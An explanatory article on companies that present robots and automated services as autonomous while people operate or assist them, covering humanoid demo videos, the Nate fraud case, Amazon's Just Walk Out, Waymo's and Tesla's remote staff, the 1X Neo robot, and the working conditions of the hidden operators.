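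- **Astribot**, a Chinese company, put the words "no teleoperation" in the corner of a video in which its S1 robot pours wine, irons and folds a shirt.
- **Figure**, an American company, released a video in March 2024. Its co-founder Brett Adcock wrote on X that there was "no teleop" and that the company had filmed it continuously at normal speed.
- **Sanctuary AI**, a Canadian company, included a title card in an April video describing its robot as autonomous.

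By October, Novak was writing that competitors had started adding the words "precisely because" people had caught Musk. The timing fits, and Astribot's choice to fold a shirt too suggests a connection. But Novak quotes nobody at the three companies about their reasons, and only Astribot put those exact words on its video. According to New Atlas, Adcock had also stressed the difference between autonomy and remote control about a week and a half before Musk's shirt video, when he showed a Figure robot operating a coffee machine. Companies with autonomous robots already had good reason to advertise the fact. Musk's video probably made such assurances more common, but he did not start the practice.

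They are also far from universal. In October 2026 the Chinese manufacturer Unitree released a promotional video in which its H2-X humanoid fights off an intruder and lifts a car off a trapped person. The video never shows whether an operator was steering the robot, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

Novella wants companies to make it standard to label every video as autonomous or teleoperated, give the playback speed if it is not normal, and keep any operators at live events in plain view. This would take almost no effort and would have prevented most of the confusion in Los Angeles. Software controlled the robots' legs there while people controlled the arms, though, so a useful label would have to cover each separately. A "no teleoperation" label can also be true of a robot that is only repeating a pre-programmed routine.

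A label also doesn't show how often the robot fails. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, looks for a single shot that covers a whole task, and says that scientific papers always require uncut footage. In one Tesla video, he found that the only uncut footage longer than a few seconds showed a slow walk on flat ground, according to NYU's *Elon Musk's humanoid robot*. Uncut footage would be a useful addition to Novella's proposal.

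### What robots can do by themselves in late 2026

Novak's latest article on robot demonstrations appears to be the one about Miami. In 2026 the research group Epoch AI assessed what robots can do without human control and found the most progress in navigation. Robots already deliver food in several cities and inspect equipment underwater. Handling objects is harder, except in warehouses, where companies can arrange the surroundings to suit the robot.

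| Task | Robot | What it has done | Epoch AI's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Amazon's Vulcan | Works at close to human speed and calls for help in rare cases | Production deployment |
| Sorting packages | Figure's humanoid | Claimed 95% accuracy over an uncut hour, about four times slower than a worker | Validated in lab |
| Folding laundry | Physical Intelligence's robots | Reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | Validated in lab |
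| Cleaning a kitchen | Figure's humanoid | Loads and unloads a dishwasher, but not small cutlery | Significant limits in lab |
| Taking out the trash | Tesla's Optimus | Picked up a bag and dropped it in an outdoor bin, without having to find its way there | Significant limits in lab |

Other companies' robots can now fold a shirt autonomously, which Optimus could not do in January 2024. Physical Intelligence's system has folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home that was new to it. DYNA Robotics' robots folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial customers in three months. Most household demonstrations are much less convincing, because they show a robot trained for one task in one place. Epoch AI warns against assuming that a robot can cope with new objects or rooms unless someone has tested this.

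Epoch AI's assessment gives some support to Novak's view that Tesla is behind companies such as Figure. The only Optimus task it covers is the trash demonstration, which took place in Tesla's own training warehouse. But Epoch AI assessed selected tasks and did not rank companies, and it could judge only what the companies had made public.

Tesla began early production of Optimus at its factory in Fremont, California, in 2026. In October, Musk expected to deliver robots to outside customers around the end of 2027, once Tesla had solved problems with their hands, durability and AI (Lambert, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, 2026). *Musk says training Tesla’s Optimus robots is like raising a toddler* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Tesla also lacks training data and wants 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy. At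 the December 3 shareholder meeting, Musk again gave late 2027 as the target for useful robots in large numbers (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting*, 2026).

Musk has complained that many impressive humanoid demonstrations are scripted routines that would not work in the real world. In October he promised to release a video, within a month or two, of Optimus doing tasks that nobody had pre-programmed. In November he again promised a genuine demonstration of everyday interaction within two months, according to Sina's *特斯拉人形机器人或迎新进展* (2026). An Optimus that Tesla exhibited in London on December 5 and 6 waved to visitors and handled objects on a table. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla Optimus makes its UK public debut at Battersea Power Station* (2026) calls this a staged demonstration but does not specify whether a person was controlling the robot.

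## Human workers behind AI services and home robots

Novak has also commented, more briefly, in Gizmodo on machines that companies want people to use every day. He objected that the chores Musk promised for Optimus would take full autonomy, unless owners wanted to hire someone far away to control the robot. "And then, what's the point?" he asked. In his article on the fall in Miami, he wrote that Tesla's Robotaxi service in Texas "still has a human babysitter". He had earlier made a similar complaint about the human drivers in the Las Vegas Loop.

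Novak does not appear to have written about Amazon's checkout-free shops, the robotaxi company Waymo or 1X's home robots. Maxwell Zeff wrote Gizmodo's news story on the Amazon shops, according to Pixel Envy's *Amazon’s ‘Just Walk Out’ Technology Is an Illusion*. There is also no sign that Novak wrote Gizmodo's *10 Modern ‘Mechanical Turks’*, a 2024 list of automated services with people behind them.

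The name comes from a chess machine that the inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen built around 1770. A robed figure sat at a cabinet with a chessboard on top. Kempelen opened the cabinet to show the clockwork inside, and the figure played a full game against a member of the audience. According to Scientific American's *A Brief History of Automatons That Were Actually People*, a player hid in a chamber beneath the board and controlled the figure by candlelight. The clockwork was only for show, a tactic Harry May also used when he took off Alpha's breastplate for reporters.

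"Mechanical Turk" is now a loose label for any automated service that relies on people, whether they do the whole job or answer an occasional question. Four services illustrate this range.

| Service | What people do | Did customers know? | Can the machine manage alone? | Does the human work train it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate, a shopping app | Placed nearly all orders, prosecutors allege | No | No, though bots later handled some orders | Unclear |
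| Amazon's Just Walk Out | Label video and check some purchases | Apparently not | Disputed | Yes |
| Waymo's robotaxis | Advise a car when its software requests help | Partly | For nearly all of the driving | Probably |
| 1X's Neo, a home robot | Control the robot during difficult chores | Yes | Not in a newspaper's test in 2025 | Yes |

### Nate

Albert Saniger founded the shopping app Nate in 2018. A shopper who found a pair of sneakers online could tap "buy" in the app, and AI was supposed to choose the size, enter the address and payment details, and confirm the order. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that the true automation rate was "effectively zero" and that hundreds of contractors at a call center in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. Saniger allegedly hid this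 from most of his employees too, telling them that the automation figures were a trade secret.

The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, is also suing him. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), an investor's employee asked in February 2020 how often a human had to get involved. Saniger replied that the automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time. He had engineers stand by during product demonstrations to make sure test purchases went through. He also gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors so that workers could complete those people's orders promptly. In June 2021 an employee confirmed to him that the automation rate was "essentially zero". That month Nate closed a funding round worth about $34 million, and Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares.

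Of the four services, Nate is the closest to the Miracle Kitchen. In both cases, a hidden person carried out the order while the promoters credited a machine. But Nate's customers could get what they had asked for, unlike the visitors in Moscow, and a shopper whose sneakers arrived lost little except some privacy. The investors, who were paying for the automation itself, lost tens of millions of dollars. The National's *Founder who used Filipino workers instead of AI to run app charged* (2025) explains that the company told them it would be able to grow because it did without people.

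Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics program at Santa Clara University, told Scientific American that some companies seem to treat hidden human workers as an interim step while the automation improves. Saniger may have seen his contractors that way. He bought AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, and prosecutors accept that automation was "always the goal". From the fall of 2021, bots completed a significant share of the orders, but they worked only on websites that engineers had trained them to use. Saniger had told investors that bots crash whenever a shop changes its pages.

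After a news article in June 2022 raised doubts about Nate's use of AI, Saniger allegedly said the company used people only for payment risk, labelling data, training and "edge cases", according to Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a law firm's review of such cases. An honest AI company might use people for all of these. Nate differed from such a company in the share of orders that people handled, which outsiders could not see.

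Nate closed in January 2023. Saniger has pleaded not guilty, and the allegations remain unproven. Lawyers at Quinn Emanuel describe his case as the first about false AI claims to head toward trial instead of a settlement. In June 2026 they reported that the criminal court would hold a status conference on November 5.

### Amazon's Just Walk Out

In a shop that uses Amazon's Just Walk Out system, the customer scans a code at the entrance, takes things from the shelves and leaves. Cameras and sensors record what she took, and Amazon charges her. The technology news site The Information reported that more than 1,000 workers in India had trained the system and reviewed some of its sales. An anonymous source who had worked on the system said it needed as many as 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales.

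Gizmodo's list entry, *Amazon Fresh ‘Just Walk Out’*, turned this into a claim that roughly 70% of customers needed review in 2022. The two figures are different, because if one confusing basket needed several reviews, 700 reviews could cover far fewer than 700 customers.

Amazon disputes the whole account. Entrepreneur quotes its spokesman Nathan Strauss as saying that staff looked into "a small minority" of visits, when the system could not determine what a shopper had taken. He said their main job was to label video to improve the system. Amazon also told Scientific American that it employed "far fewer" people on this than the reports suggested, but it would not give a number, so nobody outside the company can settle the matter. The anonymous source and the company may have been counting different things, because a worker who labels a video for training has also, in a sense, reviewed the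 sale.

Zeff exaggerated when he wrote in Gizmodo that the cashiers "were simply moved off-site". A cashier handles every sale, but even by the higher estimate, at least 300 sales in 1,000 went through without review. The Miracle Kitchen is a poor comparison for the same reason, since its operator did all the sensing and deciding, while Amazon's reviewers handled cases the software couldn't resolve.

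Dilip Kumar, the Amazon executive responsible for the technology, argued that human reviewers are common in any AI system that "places a high value on accuracy". Accuracy is a good reason to employ reviewers, but it doesn't justify keeping their number secret. Amazon also sells the system to other shops, whose owners would want to know how much of the work depends on people, since that affects what the service costs to run.

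In April 2024 Amazon began replacing Just Walk Out in its US Amazon Fresh supermarkets with carts that scan the shopping. The company was still investing in Just Walk Out, according to Forrester's *No, Amazon Isn't Killing Just Walk Out*, although some reports treated the change as the end of the technology. In Fortune's *Amazon Just Walk Out co-inventor Dilip Kumar explains changes to cashierless tech* (2024), Kumar said the carts will always be cheaper because their cost depends on the number of shoppers, while the cost of Just Walk Out depends on the floor area. Amazon says its checkout-free technologies, including the carts, are now in hundreds of locations worldwide.

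### Waymo's remote staff and Tesla's minders

Waymo uses remote assistance, in which a distant person responds to a machine's requests for help without steering it. When a car's software meets an ambiguous situation, such as an obstacle in the lane, it can send a request to an agent. The agent looks at the scene and may suggest a path, usually within seconds, which the software accepts or rejects. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. Waymo described this process in a letter of February 17, 2026, to Senator Edward Markey, whose office has published it with letters from other companies. Waymo also wrote that the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers.

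About 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of some 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). About half of the agents work in the Philippines. The low ratio of agents to cars is the best evidence that the cars drive themselves. The fleet covers more than four million miles a week. At an average of 20 miles an hour, about 1,200 cars would be in motion at any moment, or 17 for each agent, which is more than one person could steer.

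An agent's answer can still decide what a car does. Markey's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Waymo had called such information "just one additional input". Phil Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, replies in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that an accelerator pedal is also just one input, and that providing one input is enough to make someone a driver. The comparison is weakened by the ability of Waymo's software to reject the advice. But the software did not reject it in the school bus case, so that ability is a weaker safeguard than Waymo implies.

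Waymo disclosed its remote agents in a 2024 explanation of remote assistance, whereas Nate allegedly hid its workers. Waymo was less open about where the agents were and how often they helped. Its use of staff in the Philippines came out at a Senate hearing in February 2026, and Carter (2026), a member of Congress, then asked the Department of Transportation to investigate. All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo argued that the total number of requests is not material because its software answers most of them, but it could have published the number that people answer. Markey's report found no federal standards for this work.

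The companies present human help as a safety measure and, in some cases, as a way to make the help unnecessary. Waymo calls it a "helpful safety redundancy" and says better software has reduced requests per mile. Motional, another robotaxi company, told Markey that paths its staff have reviewed can become training data. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. The drop in share suggests its cars have learned to get around such obstacles, but it does not prove that total interactions have fallen.

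In a letter to Markey dated March 26, 2026, Tesla said its remote operators can go beyond giving advice and, as a last resort, take direct control of a stranded car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. The company also described its Austin service as "fully autonomous" since June 2025, a period that includes the month in which Novak complained about the babysitter. Novak's objection to that kind of description is reasonable, because a company that still needs a minder has not shown that its cars can operate without one, even if the minder rarely touches the controls.

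### Neo, the home robot with an announced operator

In October 2025 the California company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a soft-bodied humanoid that costs $20,000, or $499 a month for at least six months. For chores that Neo cannot do alone, the owner schedules an "Expert Mode" session, in which a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset controls the robot. Owners can keep the robot out of parts of the house, and 1X may also be able to blur people in the picture, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*.

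Merritt (2026) reports in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* that Neo did nothing autonomously when Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tested it. Stern wrote that the robot took two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly toppled over while closing the dishwasher, even with a "human puppet master". Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, told her that buyers accept a "social contract": the company needs data from their homes to improve the robot. He expected Neo to do most household tasks autonomously once it shipped in 2026.

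John Gruber quotes Stern in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025), calls the product a scam, and does not believe it will ever achieve practical autonomy. "Scam" is too strong, because the company tells buyers about the operator before they pay. The Miracle Kitchen comparison fails for the same reason. But buyers do have to trust Børnich's forecast, and Musk's record with Optimus is a reason to be careful with such forecasts.

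Neo is also the best test of Novak's question about the point of a remotely operated robot. The Robot Report suggests that 1X should market it openly as a body for remote workers, who could clean homes and hotels or help in eldercare facilities from miles away. That would be useful to some people, but if a person controls every movement, the customer must pay at least an hour of wages for an hour of housework, as well as paying for the robot. This can be cheaper than an ordinary cleaner only if the operator earns much less, or if the software does enough for one operator to look after several robots, as Waymo's agents do with cars. Novak is therefore right to doubt a robot that needs its own full-time operator, but a remotely operated robot makes sense once it does most of the work itself.

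### The workers' side

Hiding a robot's operator also hides the operator's pay and working conditions. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*, an essay based on a year of research inside a robotics laboratory, describes a speaker who asked a humanoid robot for a hug in front of an audience. The robot hugged him while an operator, out of the audience's sight, controlled every movement through a headset. Such work takes intensive training, but the operators got no credit for it. The essay argues that junior workers and those in insecure jobs bear most of this burden, and that companies are harder to hold responsible for harm when the public thinks of their machines as independent.

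The essay goes too far in calling machine autonomy "a performance" rather than a real feature, since 70 people could not drive Waymo's fleet. But its argument about labor does not depend on that claim, because an agent in the Philippines has working hours and wages whether she answers occasional questions or steers all day.

Once companies admit to having such workers, outsiders can at least ask about them. May Mobility, another company Markey questioned, told him that its agents work shifts of seven hours and 45 minutes, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. It records their screens and dismisses agents who keep making the same mistakes. Markey's report covers safety, privacy and national security, but not pay. In the Nate case, the SEC and the prosecutors cite the contractors as evidence that Saniger deceived investors, but don't mention what he paid them.
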